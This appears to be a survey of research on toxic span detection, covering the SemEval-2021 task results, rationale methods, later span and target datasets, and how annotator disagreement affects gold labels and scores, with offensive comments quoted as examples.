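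Some of these misses matter more than others. When annotators highlighted "Bunch of cowards", S-NLP's system marked "cowards", which would still show a moderator where the insult was. It marked nothing in "big, fat, orange buffoon", and only "burn them" in "burn them at the stake". None of the words in that last phrase is an insult, so a system has to recognise the threat in the whole phrase. Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs (2021), in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, tried to help their system with such phrases by combining information from several layers of DistilBERT. This improved their results, and they finished 14th with 68.54%.

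Long spans were also rare, so a system could do poorly on them and still score well overall. Ding and Jurgens counted only 21 test posts with gold spans of five or more words, and their fine-tuned RoBERTa averaged 0.35 on these.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that many systems did not mark function words such as "of" and "and", even in the middle of a toxic phrase. In the training data, these words are nearly always outside a toxic span. Omitting them lowered a system's score when the gold span included them, because F1 was calculated over characters. If the gold span is "piece of crap", which has 13 characters, a system that marks "piece" and "crap" but not "of" or the spaces gets an F1 of 0.82, and one that marks only "crap" gets 0.47.

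Even spaces affected the scores. Pluciński and Klimczak calculated that spaces made up 9.5% of the characters labelled toxic in the training data, and they raised their score slightly by filling single-character gaps between marked words.

### Names of groups

Some systems marked the name of a group as if it were an insult. Ding and Jurgens report that their fine-tuned RoBERTa marked "Sicilian" in a comment comparing a political party to the Sicilian Mafia, although the gold labels for the comment were empty. According to Pavlopoulos and colleagues, Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs traced biased treatment of racial and ethnic terms to the toxic spans in the training data and to the text used to train the underlying language models.

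Such mistakes have little effect on the score, but they could be harmful on a real site. A moderator who sees "Muslims" highlighted may conclude that the word itself is toxic, and a site that automatically hides toxic words would hide the names of the groups people were discussing.

S-NLP dealt with this by deleting any marked span that matched a list of identity terms. Together with trimming punctuation, the filter raised the teacher's score by 0.14 points. Because it ignored context, the filter also deleted some correct marks, including group names that annotators had highlighted as part of an attack and actual slurs that were on the list.

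### Mistakes in the gold labels

Teams that examined their errors often blamed the annotation. The organisers list three kinds of annotation mistake that participants reported: missed toxic words, harmless words marked as toxic, and insults that were repeated in a post but marked only once. Some spans also began or ended in the middle of a word. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* gives the example of a comment containing "except for one thing", in which the gold span was "r one th".

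Ding and Jurgens took a random sample of 200 posts on which one of their systems disagreed with the gold labels and sorted them by problem. A post could have more than one.

| What they found | Share of the 200 posts |
|---|---|
| The system marked toxic words that the gold labels left out | 50.5% |
| The system missed toxic words in the gold labels | 40.5% |
| The system marked harmless words | 13.5% |
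| The gold labels marked harmless words | 0.5% |

Two researchers judged that the gold labels were missing toxic words in about half of the posts where their system lost points, and that in 58 of those 101 posts nothing was marked at all. Annotators also treated the same insult inconsistently, marking "hypocrite" in one comment but not "Hypocrites!" in another. The two researchers knew what their system had answered, so the true share of faulty labels could be lower, but Nguyen and colleagues independently reached a similar view of the empty posts.

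### The case for rationales

The rationale methods all scored below the word list, but Pavlopoulos and colleagues considered them promising because their classifiers don't need span labels. Millions of comments already have whole-post labels, while highlighting words takes annotators extra time. Pluciński and Klimczak make a similar point about annotation effort, and add that a moderator may need to see only the few most toxic words in a comment, which a rationale method can find even if it misses the milder ones.

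The best methods scored only slightly lower. SHAP with BERT reached 59.87%, and LIME with two much simpler classifiers reached 58.88% and 59.21%. Ding and Jurgens instead used LIME to label words in 800,000 Reddit comments, half of them toxic, and trained RoBERTa on these labels. Without training on the competition's data, this system scored 61.3%, though the team had used the gold spans to set LIME's cut-off. Fine-tuning it on the gold spans raised the score to about 66%, still below the 67.5% that RoBERTa reached when trained on the gold spans alone. LIME tended to mark short spans, and the system learned to do the same.

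Attention was less dependable. Pluciński and Klimczak suggest that a classifier can put most of its attention on one very toxic word, since that is enough to recognise the comment as toxic, and the other words then fall below the cut-off. In the 2022 follow-up, Pavlopoulos and colleagues extracted rationales from the attention of two classifiers and found that the better classifier produced worse rationales. BERT separated toxic posts from harmless ones with an AUC of 96.1%, compared with 90.9% for an LSTM, but its rationales scored 49.1%, compared with 57.7% for the LSTM's.

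The LSTM's result still best supports the organisers' position. After they added 80,000 comments labelled as whole posts, its score rose to 58.8%, almost matching the 58.9% of an LSTM trained directly on toxic spans. The best tagger in that experiment, built on SpanBERT, reached 63.0%.

Rationales also have an advantage that the competition's scores could not capture. A tagger learns to imitate annotators, so if a site uses a separate classifier to flag posts, the tagger may highlight "crook" in a comment that the classifier flagged because of some harmless word. The moderator would then see a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the flag. A rationale method tries to find the words that affected the classifier's decision. If a harmless word caused the flag, the method may lose points for highlighting it, even though someone checking the classifier would want to know about that word.

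### Proposals for later competitions

Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggested separate tracks for systems that learn from span labels and systems that do not, so that rationale methods would not compete directly with taggers. The track for systems that do not learn from span labels would need a rule about cut-offs, since several teams had used gold spans to set theirs. The organisers also proposed that systems distinguish insults, threats and profanity, which are sometimes easier to define than toxicity in general.

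They recommended more annotators per post to reduce ambiguity and mistakes in the labels. That should make the majority less dependent on any one person, but votes could still split between different words.

They were also concerned about how little the teams had disclosed. Only 36 of the 91 teams described their systems, and according to the organisers, most of the rest were students short of time. A group could in principle enter under several names to get around the limit on submissions. The missing papers also limited what others could learn from the competition. For example, the team in fourth place combined RoBERTa taggers but never published a description.

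## What has span annotation added since 2021?

Newer datasets combine marked words with other labels, such as the class of the post or the group it attacks. Researchers have used these datasets to test whether highlighted words explain a classifier's decision and to link each insult to its target. They have also tested span detectors on posts from unfamiliar sources, where a ready-made list of abusive words did better than a fine-tuned BERT.

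### Words that justify a label

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) appeared in December 2020, a month before the toxic spans competition, and contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three crowd workers classified each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and named the communities it targeted. If the majority chose hate speech or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words, called rationales, that justified the label.

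Workers highlighted about 5.5 words per post, and the average post had 23. Slurs were among the words they highlighted most, along with "white" and a spelling of "Muslims". The workers were explaining how they had labelled the post, so they often marked the group under attack as well as the insult.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Highlighted words can convince a moderator even if they had little effect on a classifier's decision, so researchers test explanations for plausibility and faithfulness separately. An explanation is plausible if it matches what people would highlight, and faithful if it shows what the classifier relied on.

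Mathew and colleagues measured plausibility in several ways. Token F1 works like character F1 but counts words. IOU F1 is stricter. It counts two spans as a match only if their "intersection over union", the number of words they share divided by the number covered by either, is above 0.5. For example, people might highlight "lying crooks" in the invented comment "Those lying crooks in parliament disgust me". If a system marks only "crooks", the overlap is 1/2, so there is no match, although token F1 is 0.67. If it marks "Those lying crooks", the overlap is 2/3, so there is a match.

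To measure faithfulness, they ran the classifier again on altered versions of the post. With *P* for the probability it gives to its original verdict, the two measures are:

comprehensiveness = P(whole post) − P(post without the marked words)

sufficiency = P(whole post) − P(marked words alone)

Suppose a classifier gives the comment about parliament a 0.90 probability of being offensive. Removing "lying crooks" lowers the probability to 0.30, and this drop of 0.60 is the comprehensiveness. With only those two words, the probability is 0.85, so the sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Sufficiency can be negative, when the marked words alone get a higher probability than the whole comment.

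Both measures run the classifier on broken sentences unlike those it was trained on, so the odd input may cause some of the change in probability. Mathew and colleagues also removed or kept five words in every post, even when a post had only one slur.

### The best classifiers did not give the best explanations

Mathew and colleagues trained some classifiers on the class labels alone and others on both the labels and the rationales, training the latter's attention weights to be higher on the highlighted words. They then extracted explanations from the attention weights or with LIME, as some teams had done in the 2021 competition.

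| Classifier and source of explanation | Macro-F1 of the classifier | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention | 0.674 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.674 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT with rationales, attention | 0.687 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT with rationales, LIME | 0.687 | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| LSTM with rationales, attention | 0.629 | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |

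The words picked out by the LSTM's attention matched people's highlighting best, but removing them lowered the probability of the model's prediction by only 0.28 on average. LIME's explanations of the rationale-trained BERT matched less closely but had the highest comprehensiveness (the size of this drop) in the table. A moderator would probably find the LSTM's words more convincing, though they affected the model's decision less.

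Training on rationales did help BERT classify posts slightly better, and made it less likely to confuse harmless and toxic posts about the same community. Its combined AUC score for ten communities rose from 0.762 to 0.807. However, its attention matched the human rationales less closely, even though it had been trained to imitate them.

Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, show that this last result depended on the training method. A newer method for aligning attention with rationales raised token F1 on HateXplain to 0.651 and IOU F1 from 0.120 to 0.539. Sufficiency improved from 0.160 to −0.013, so the marked words alone were now enough to produce the verdict. Although the explanations became far more human-like, comprehensiveness stayed almost the same, at 0.417, so removing the marked words affected the decision about as much as before.

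### Whose reasons?

Muscato and colleagues also compared the annotators with one another. On HateXplain, the overlap between two annotators' rationales averaged 0.35, below the 0.5 that IOU F1 requires for a match. In a Portuguese dataset of comments about Brazilian politicians, which two experts labelled, the overlap was 0.67.

One HateXplain post uses "idiot" for people who favour illegal immigration and Muslim refugees. All three annotators highlighted "immigration" and "islamic", but only one highlighted "idiot". That annotator labelled the post offensive, and the other two labelled it hate speech. A majority vote over the words therefore drops "idiot", the only ordinary insult in the post and probably the first word a toxic spans annotator would have marked.

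Instead of using the vote, researchers can weight each word according to how many annotators chose it. Muscato and colleagues conclude that these "soft" rationales generally work better, but their results are mixed. With the newer training method, soft rationales raised token F1 on HateXplain from 0.651 to 0.681 but lowered it on the Portuguese data from 0.745 to 0.655. The researchers used a single random seed, so small differences between versions could be due to chance.

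### Who is the insult aimed at?

A toxic span marks offensive words but not their target. In "Canadians are very friendly, but their politicians are shit", a toxic spans system would mark the last word, and a program that then looked for a group name might decide the tweet attacks Canadians. *Target-Based Offensive Language Identification* (Zampieri, Morgan and colleagues, 2023) introduced TBO, a dataset that links offensive words to their targets. Annotators described each tweet with one or more triples, each giving the target, the offensive words, and whether those words harm the target.

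| Tweet, shortened | Target | Offensive words | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Liberals are all Kookoo" | Liberals | Kookoo | yes |
| "Says the fat Antifa member" | Antifa member | fat | yes |
| "Oh shit stay safe" | none | shit | no |
| "Master of None was so fucking good" | Master of None | fucking | no |

A single sentence can need several triples. "Peter is an idiot and an asshole, and so is John" has four, because each man receives both insults.

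The dataset has 4,673 tweets and 8,020 triples. Zampieri and colleagues took the tweets from SOLID, the machine-labelled collection used in OffensEval 2020, choosing only those that SOLID's models had scored as probably offensive. The annotators still judged that 1,338 of them (29%) contained nothing harmful to anyone. OffensEval's rules would count friendly swearing as offensive, so the harm labels give a moderator useful extra information.

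The triples proved hard to predict. The best system reached a token F1 of 0.442 for targets and 0.256 for offensive words, and an F1 of 0.233 for complete triples. A BERT tagger scored 0.236 on the offensive words, although similar taggers had reached about 0.65 on the toxic spans data. The measures differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Zampieri and colleagues report good agreement between annotators on targets (a kappa of 0.78) and harmfulness (0.81) but give no figure for the offensive words, so inconsistent marking may be part of the reason. *Muted* (2023) later used attention maps to find both the targets and the offensive words in TBO, in English and German.

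### One dataset for toxicity, target and span

In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) merged the posts from the toxic spans competition, HateXplain, TBO and two other collections into a dataset of about 298,000 examples. One of these collections consists of comments written by GPT-3. Each example is labelled for whether it is toxic, which of 24 target categories applies (including "no target"), and which words are toxic.

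Students labelled 11,498 examples by hand. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa), was 0.56 on toxicity, 0.66 on targets and 0.55 on spans. The best models from the tests then labelled the rest. A system trained on the full collection would therefore learn many of its spans from another model and could repeat that model's mistakes.

The student annotators could mark individual words or a whole sentence, and they chose the whole sentence in a third of the toxic examples. In the 2021 competition, raters who thought a whole comment was toxic were supposed to tick a box, which could leave the gold label empty. If annotators judge a whole comment toxic, its label can therefore be empty in the 2021 dataset but cover every word in the students' dataset.

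A SpanBERT model fine-tuned on the students' labels marked toxic words with an F1 of 0.70 on the test set's toxic examples, of which there were about 465. GPT-4o, the best language model that received only instructions, reached 0.65. It found more of the toxic words than SpanBERT (a recall of 0.79 compared with 0.71) but also marked many harmless words, with a precision of 0.55.

Atil and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helped. They asked some models to think step by step, and tried Llama models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

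| Model and form of reasoning | F1 without | F1 with | Recall without | Recall with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, step by step | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama 70B, step by step | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Llama 70B, R1 training | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Llama 8B, step by step | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Llama 8B, R1 training | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

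Reasoning raised recall in four of the six comparisons but F1 in only three. The larger R1-trained Llama found 87% of the toxic words, but more than half of the words it marked were harmless. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, which had no non-reasoning counterpart in the test, scored 0.49.

Atil and colleagues conclude that the models have weak social reasoning skills. For spans, a simpler explanation is that SpanBERT was trained on several thousand toxic examples whose spans the same students had marked, so it could pick up their habits, such as when to mark a whole sentence. The language models had to infer these habits from a prompt. One similar example improved the Llama models and two improved Claude, but none of these models overtook SpanBERT. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

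### Marked words in more languages

Several later competitions also involved marking words or targets, including a task on Tamil-English comments, the Italian HODI task in 2023, and CCL25-Eval, a Chinese task on fine-grained hate speech, in 2025.

Another way to get span data is to mark words in posts from older competitions. *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 6,004 Hindi and 6,334 English tweets from HASOC and 4,492 Telugu comments from a 2024 competition. Three people annotated each post. Agreement was between 61% and 80% in the first rounds, so the researchers gave the annotators more guidance and had them relabel the data. Fleiss's kappa then reached 0.81 to 0.85. Much of that gain may come from teaching the annotators a common convention, which makes the data more consistent but hides some real differences of opinion.

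Rehman and colleagues compared classifiers trained on the human marks with language models that were only prompted. Their system, X-MuTeST, combines the words its classifier relied on with those chosen by Llama 3.1.

| Token F1 | English | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.461 | 0.394 | 0.389 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.400 | 0.426 | 0.515 |
| Mistral | 0.393 | 0.398 | 0.345 |
| Best trained classifier without a language model | 0.475 | 0.418 | 0.575 |
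| X-MuTeST | 0.513 | 0.434 | 0.623 |

In Hindi, Llama matched the human annotators' marks slightly better than the best trained classifier did, even though it was given none of those marks. In one Hindi comment, which translates roughly as "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark," the annotators marked the words for "feels offended", "dogs" and "bark". GPT-3.5, Llama and Mistral all identified "dogs" but missed the other two expressions, which are also very offensive in Hindi.

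The high Telugu scores are less impressive than they look. The average Telugu comment has 6.5 words, of which annotators marked about 3.1. For a hateful comment of that length, a program that marked every word would have a precision of 3.1 / 6.5 = 0.48 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.65. That is higher than any system's score in the table, although the program's output would not help a moderator.

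### Span detectors on unfamiliar posts

A span detector trained on one site would be much more useful if it also worked on another. Schouten and colleagues tested this in both directions between HateXplain and the toxic spans data, which come from comments on news sites. This table gives character F1 on HateXplain's toxic posts:

| Method | Trained on HateXplain | Trained on news comments |
|---|---|---|
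| BERT tagger | 74.9% | 42.7% |
| Word list built from the training posts | 64.7% | 24.6% |
| Rationales from a BERT classifier | 54.0% | 34.2% |
| Wiegand's shorter ready-made list | 47.4% | 47.4% |

(The ready-made list needs no training, so its score cannot change.)

On the new source, word lists built from training posts kept 34% of their original score, fine-tuned models about 50% and rationale methods 62%, averaged over both directions of transfer. However, the rationale methods started from a lower score, and a ready-made word list did best in both directions.

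Schouten and colleagues attribute the fall to differences in how communities use toxic language, but differences in annotation probably matter as well. HateXplain's workers marked words to justify a label, often including the name of a group, whereas the news comment raters looked for toxic words. A detector that correctly learned from HateXplain to mark "Muslims" would lose points for doing so on the news comments. In their 2022 follow-up, Pavlopoulos and colleagues took every word that HateXplain's workers had highlighted and marked it wherever it occurred in the toxic spans data. This scored 10.6%, compared with 7.3% for random marking and 41.0% for a list built the same way from the toxic spans data.

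Extra training on HateXplain did not help either. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* trained BERT on that dataset before fine-tuning it on the competition's posts. The model scored 63.3%, compared with 65.4% without the extra step.

Schouten and colleagues also examined 450 errors by hand. The ready-made lists often failed because the program matched strings of letters without checking where words began and ended. It marked "lame" inside "blame", and only part of "stupidity". Fixing this should be easy, so the lists could probably do better than their scores in the table. BERT made fewer of these mistakes, but it missed openly abusive words more often in the news comments. Such misses were involved in 32% of its errors there, compared with 2% of the list's. BERT also sometimes marked the target of the abuse, such as "republican" in a post telling Republicans they were unwelcome.

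The researchers considered the gold label doubtful in 41% of the errors on HateXplain and 24% of those on the news comments. Even a perfect detector would therefore lose points on both datasets. The study covered two datasets and one language model, so its evidence that detectors can fail on a new source is stronger than its evidence that word lists are generally better.

Screening out harmless posts with a second BERT model worked well within the news comments but caused problems when the training and test posts came from different sources. When Schouten and colleagues trained the screening model on HateXplain and used it on news comments, it misclassified so many toxic comments as harmless that the score of Wiegand's longer list on toxic comments fell from 46.1% to 23.4%, even though the list was unchanged.

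### Does a civil rewrite remove the toxic words?

Some researchers want to suggest a politer version of a toxic comment before its writer posts it. Pavlopoulos and colleagues used their best span detector, built on SpanBERT, to examine 2,778 toxic comments that crowd workers had rewritten for another project. The detector found toxic spans in 1,354 of the originals. In all but six of these, the workers had changed every toxic span.

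In some of the six, the workers softened the context instead. "He's not that stupid" became "he's not stupid", which keeps the marked word but is arguably less insulting. The detector also found toxic words in 93 of the rewritten comments. Some of these were still rude, such as one that dropped "freaking" but kept "narcissistic". Others were false alarms, such as one where the detector marked "useless" after a worker changed "total garbage" to "totally useless".

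So when people rewrite comments, they nearly always change the words that a detector would mark. But the same detector both supplied the spans and checked the rewrites, so this test cannot show what happened to insults it misses. The detector found no span in just over half of the original comments.

The researchers then tested two automatic rewriters, both built on the language model T5. One had learned from 2,222 pairs of toxic comments and human rewrites. The other had learned from separate collections of toxic and civil comments, without any pairs. On posts with human-marked toxic spans, the results were:

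| | Trained on pairs | Trained without pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed every toxic span | 62.0% | 96.9% |
| Changed every toxic span, and a classifier found the result civil | 54.7% | 92.0% |
| Similarity in meaning to the original, all posts | 82.1% | 34.5% |

The second rewriter looks far better in every row except the last. It often invented new content, and changing a comment's subject also removes the insult. The first rewriter stayed closer to the writer's meaning but left toxic words in more than a third of the posts. Of the posts where it changed every toxic span, the classifier still judged about one in eight toxic.

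### What a span cannot show

Some comments have no toxic words to change. Pavlopoulos and colleagues give the example "So tired of all these Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture". The hostility is in the claim about a group, and every word would be harmless in another comment, so the gold label marks no span. In the collection of rewritten comments, a classifier gave posts with no detected span an average toxicity of 0.80, compared with 0.94 for those with one, but still classified most of them as toxic.

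Sarcasm and stereotypes cause the same difficulty. Marking "delicate" or "flowers" in the EDOS comment about women as delicate flowers would not show someone who missed the problem why the comment is objectionable. TRuST's annotators could mark a whole sentence, which records that the sentence is toxic but gives a moderator little more information than a label for the whole post would.

The toxicity of other comments depends on context outside the text, such as whether they are part of a long campaign against one person. Mathew and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers had no access to a writer's profile or earlier posts. A span detector trained on isolated posts has the same limitation, however accurately it marks the words.

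Written explanations could describe an implication or mention an earlier message, and Muscato and colleagues suggest studying them next. These explanations would need the same two tests as highlighted words. A language model can write a persuasive explanation of why a comment is hateful even if something else led it to apply that label, and a moderator may find a fluent paragraph harder to doubt than a badly placed highlight.

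## What does a score mean when annotators disagree about the right answer?

Suppose seven annotators judge two comments. All seven call comment A toxic, but only four say the same of comment B. A majority vote gives both comments the same gold label, so a detector gains or loses the same amount on each:

| Comment | Votes for "toxic" | Votes for "harmless" | Gold label | Detector answers "toxic" | Detector answers "harmless" |
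|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | Toxic | Correct | Error |
| B | 4 | 3 | Toxic | Correct | Error |

If a detector doesn't flag comment B, its score drops as much as if it had missed comment A, even though three annotators would have agreed with leaving B unflagged. The gold label doesn't show how close the vote was or which annotators were outvoted.

The label for comment B is also unstable. If four-sevenths of all potential annotators would call it toxic, a new panel of seven would reach the opposite verdict about 35% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 7% of the time. Adding annotators makes the label more stable, but 43% of potential annotators would still disagree with it.

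### How often is the vote close?

Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, collected five votes on each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. The annotators were unanimous on 42% of the tweets, split four to one on 29% and split three to two on 28%. Their counts show that close votes were more common when the majority found a tweet offensive:

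| Majority verdict | 5 to 0 | 4 to 1 | 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 26% | 33% | 41% |
| Not offensive | 50% | 28% | 23% |

One changed vote would have removed the "offensive" label from 41% of the tweets that had it. Ordinary tweets are less divisive than those in this sample. The researchers deliberately took nearly two-thirds of the sample from tweets on which five versions of a classifier disagreed, although such tweets made up only about 8% of those they had collected. When all five versions classified a tweet as harmless, the annotators split three to two only 8% of the time.

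Many of the close votes involved rhetorical questions, missing context or swearing without a target. The annotators split three to two on "Amen! Enough of this crap!" and on a tweet about throwing "this clowns bike" off a bridge.

### Agreement figures that look alike

Organisers usually publish a figure for how well their annotators agreed, but the figures often measure different things.

| Competition | Measure | What annotators judged | Result |
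|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic spans, 35 posts | Cohen's kappa | Each character | 0.61 |
| Toxic spans, samples of up to 1,000 posts | Cohen's kappa | Each character | Above 0.55 |
| HatEval, English | Average confidence | Hate speech | 0.83 |
| | | Target | 0.70 |
| | | Aggressiveness | 0.73 |
| HatEval, Spanish | Average confidence | Hate speech | 0.89 |
| | | Target | 0.47 |
| | | Aggressiveness | 0.47 |

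These numbers don't show that people agree more about hate speech than about toxic words. For the toxic spans data, Pavlopoulos and colleagues calculated kappa for every pair of raters on a post, treating each character as a separate decision, and then averaged over posts. Suppose one rater highlights "idiot" in a 200-character post and another highlights "complete idiot". They agree on 191 characters, or 95.5%. But because both leave nearly the whole post unmarked, they would agree on about 90.9% by chance. Kappa is (0.955 − 0.9085) / (1 − 0.9085), or 0.51, although both raters found the same insult. If they had highlighted different words, kappa would have been slightly below zero. An average of 0.61 could mean that raters mostly found the same insults but disagreed about how much text to highlight, or that they agreed perfectly on some posts and not at all on others.

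HatEval's "confidence" came from the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight and combines agreement between workers with each worker's reliability. It can't be just the share of workers who gave the most popular answer, because on a yes-or-no question that share is never below 0.5. The Spanish figures suggest that workers had far more trouble with the target and aggressiveness than with hate speech, but they describe only the crowd's work. The HatEval organisers added two expert labels to each tweet's crowd label and used the majority of the three, so the experts could overrule the crowd.

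Two measures of agreement can give opposite impressions of the same votes. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, reports a case in which three annotators gave the same label to 84% of items. Fleiss's kappa was only 0.25, while Gwet's AC1, a measure less sensitive to uneven classes, was 0.88. Pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time on average, which, with a kappa of 0.25, implies that about 92% of all votes were for the same label. Two people voting at random in those proportions would agree 85% of the time, and kappa is low because 89% is only slightly higher. The same can easily happen with toxic language, because toxic posts are rare in a random sample. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends examining the pattern of disagreements and publishing confidence intervals, which would be particularly useful for a figure based on 35 posts.

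### Can a system score higher than the annotators agree?

A system is scored against the majority label, which can be much more predictable than any one annotator's label. Its score can therefore exceed the agreement between annotators, which *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposed as roughly an upper limit on a classifier's performance. That limit seems plausible because we would hardly expect a program to give the "right" answer more reliably than people do.

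Suppose each annotator gives the most common opinion on a post 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If the gold label is the majority vote of five annotators, it matches the most common opinion 94% of the time. A system that always gives that opinion would therefore match 94% of the gold labels, far more than the 68% agreement between two annotators.

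A system can also learn to copy one annotator or one team. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) found that the supposed ceiling did not apply to a dataset of brain recordings, and gave this as the reason.

A system can score high even when annotators disagree, but the score is harder to interpret. The system may have learned what most people find offensive, or only what these annotators tended to mark. If they labelled every post containing a swear word as offensive, a detector that did the same would score well, even if other annotators would have judged half of those posts harmless.

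Gold labels are hard to predict for posts that closely divide annotators. In *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) examined how 14 leading systems did on four datasets of abusive, hateful or sexist posts. When 40% to 60% of annotators had chosen a label, the systems were wrong 46% of the time, which is close to guessing. If two detectors differ only on such posts, the gap between their scores is weak evidence that either is better.

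Tweets with close votes also make poorer training data. In the 2021 study, a BERT model trained on 900 unanimous tweets scored 0.746, compared with 0.734 for four-to-one tweets and 0.639 for three-to-two tweets. Leonardelli and colleagues still found a useful signal in the closest votes. They recommend including more ambiguous posts in test sets, because a test made up of clear cases makes systems look better than they are.

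### Noise or a difference of opinion?

Organisers have traditionally treated disagreement as noise and tried to reduce it with clearer guidelines, better training and more raters. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this approach prescriptive, because annotators apply a rule someone else wrote. In a descriptive approach, annotators give their own opinions and researchers keep the differences between them.

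To compare personal judgement with labelling by set criteria, one experiment randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful, another applied detailed guidelines, and the third had only a short definition of hate speech.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
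|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, which is good evidence that organisers can produce consistent labels if they want to. The short definition had no measurable effect, so a competition that gives its annotators only a sentence or two about toxicity is probably collecting personal opinions, even if its organisers believe everyone is applying the same rule.

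*Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that most hate speech datasets should be prescriptive, since researchers build them to train classifiers, which need consistent labels. A platform with a written policy also needs them. But consistent labels aren't necessarily fair or correct. The guidelines replace the annotators' opinions with those of whoever wrote them, and no set of guidelines covers every post.

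The case for keeping disagreement depends on what causes it. Leonardelli and colleagues report that annotators who later reviewed the test part of the 2021 tweets attributed over 65% of the disagreements to subjective judgment, about 20% to ambiguous wording, about 15% to missing information and less than 1% to carelessness. The last figure needs some caution because the researchers had already removed workers who failed too many test questions, and the later annotators could only infer why someone had voted a certain way. Better instructions might also have settled some of the "subjective" cases, as they did for Röttger and colleagues.

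The choice therefore depends on what the labels are for. A site needs prescriptive labels to apply its rules consistently, but it needs the range of opinion to find out how many of its users a comment would upset. Röttger and colleagues' main complaint is that most datasets have suited neither purpose, because their annotators relied too much on their own opinions to apply a rule consistently and were too few to serve as a survey.

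### Whose majority?

If votes reflect people's beliefs, the gold label depends on whom the organisers recruit. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts and answer questions about their views. Five of the posts expressed anti-Black prejudice without swear words, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". This table shows how the annotators' characteristics were related to how offensive they found those five:

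| Annotator's belief or identity | Association with a higher rating |
|---|---|
| Endorses racist beliefs | r = −0.51 |
| Believes that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 |
| Supports free use of offensive speech | r = −0.39 |
| Politically conservative | r = −0.37 |
| Women compared with men | d = 0.32 |
| Black annotators compared with white ones | d = 0.30 |

A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and a value of −0.51 means that differences in racist beliefs account for about a quarter of the variation in ratings. The other measure, *d*, is the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On a five-point scale, Black annotators gave the posts an average of 3.85 and white annotators 3.59. Converted to correlations, the gaps for gender and race would be about 0.16 and 0.10, so beliefs predicted ratings better than gender or race did. A panel with the right mix of races and genders may therefore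 still have badly skewed political views.

More conservative annotators rated anti-Black posts as less toxic but posts in African American English as more toxic. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, racist beliefs were again associated with lower ratings of anti-Black posts. These associations don't prove that the beliefs caused the ratings, and the participants were all in one country. Sap and colleagues also found that, on anti-Black posts, scores from Jigsaw's Perspective classifier more closely matched the ratings of people with stronger racist beliefs, which suggests that a detector can reproduce one group's judgment while appearing neutral.

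In HS-Brexit, a much smaller dataset, three Muslim immigrants to Britain and three other people labelled 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit for hate speech. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants saw hate and the others did not, though six people can't represent two communities. These tweets have three votes for each label and therefore no majority, and the organisers of the 2023 SemEval task chose the gold label for ties at random.

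### Scoring systems against the votes

In SemEval's Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) tasks, systems predict how the annotators voted. If three out of five annotators find a tweet offensive, the target is 0.6. Researchers call this a soft label and call the usual single answer a hard label.

The first edition, in 2021, combined six datasets on language and images, but only one of them, on humour, involved a subjective judgment. More than 100 research groups downloaded the data and very few submitted results, perhaps because the organisers' own systems were too hard to beat. The 2023 edition concentrated on abuse and attracted about 30 teams:

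| Dataset | Subject | Items | Annotators per item | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit | Hate speech in English tweets | 1,120 | 6 | 69% |
| ArMIS | Sexism in Arabic tweets | 943 | 3 | 65% |
| ConvAbuse | Abuse of chatbots, in English | 4,050 | 2 to 8 | 86% |
| MD-Agreement | Offensive English tweets | 10,753 | 5 | 42% |

(MD-Agreement is the 2021 collection described above.)

The main measure in 2023 was cross-entropy. With *p* for the share of annotators who called a post offensive and *q* for the system's probability, the formula is:

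cross-entropy = −[p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln (1 − q)]

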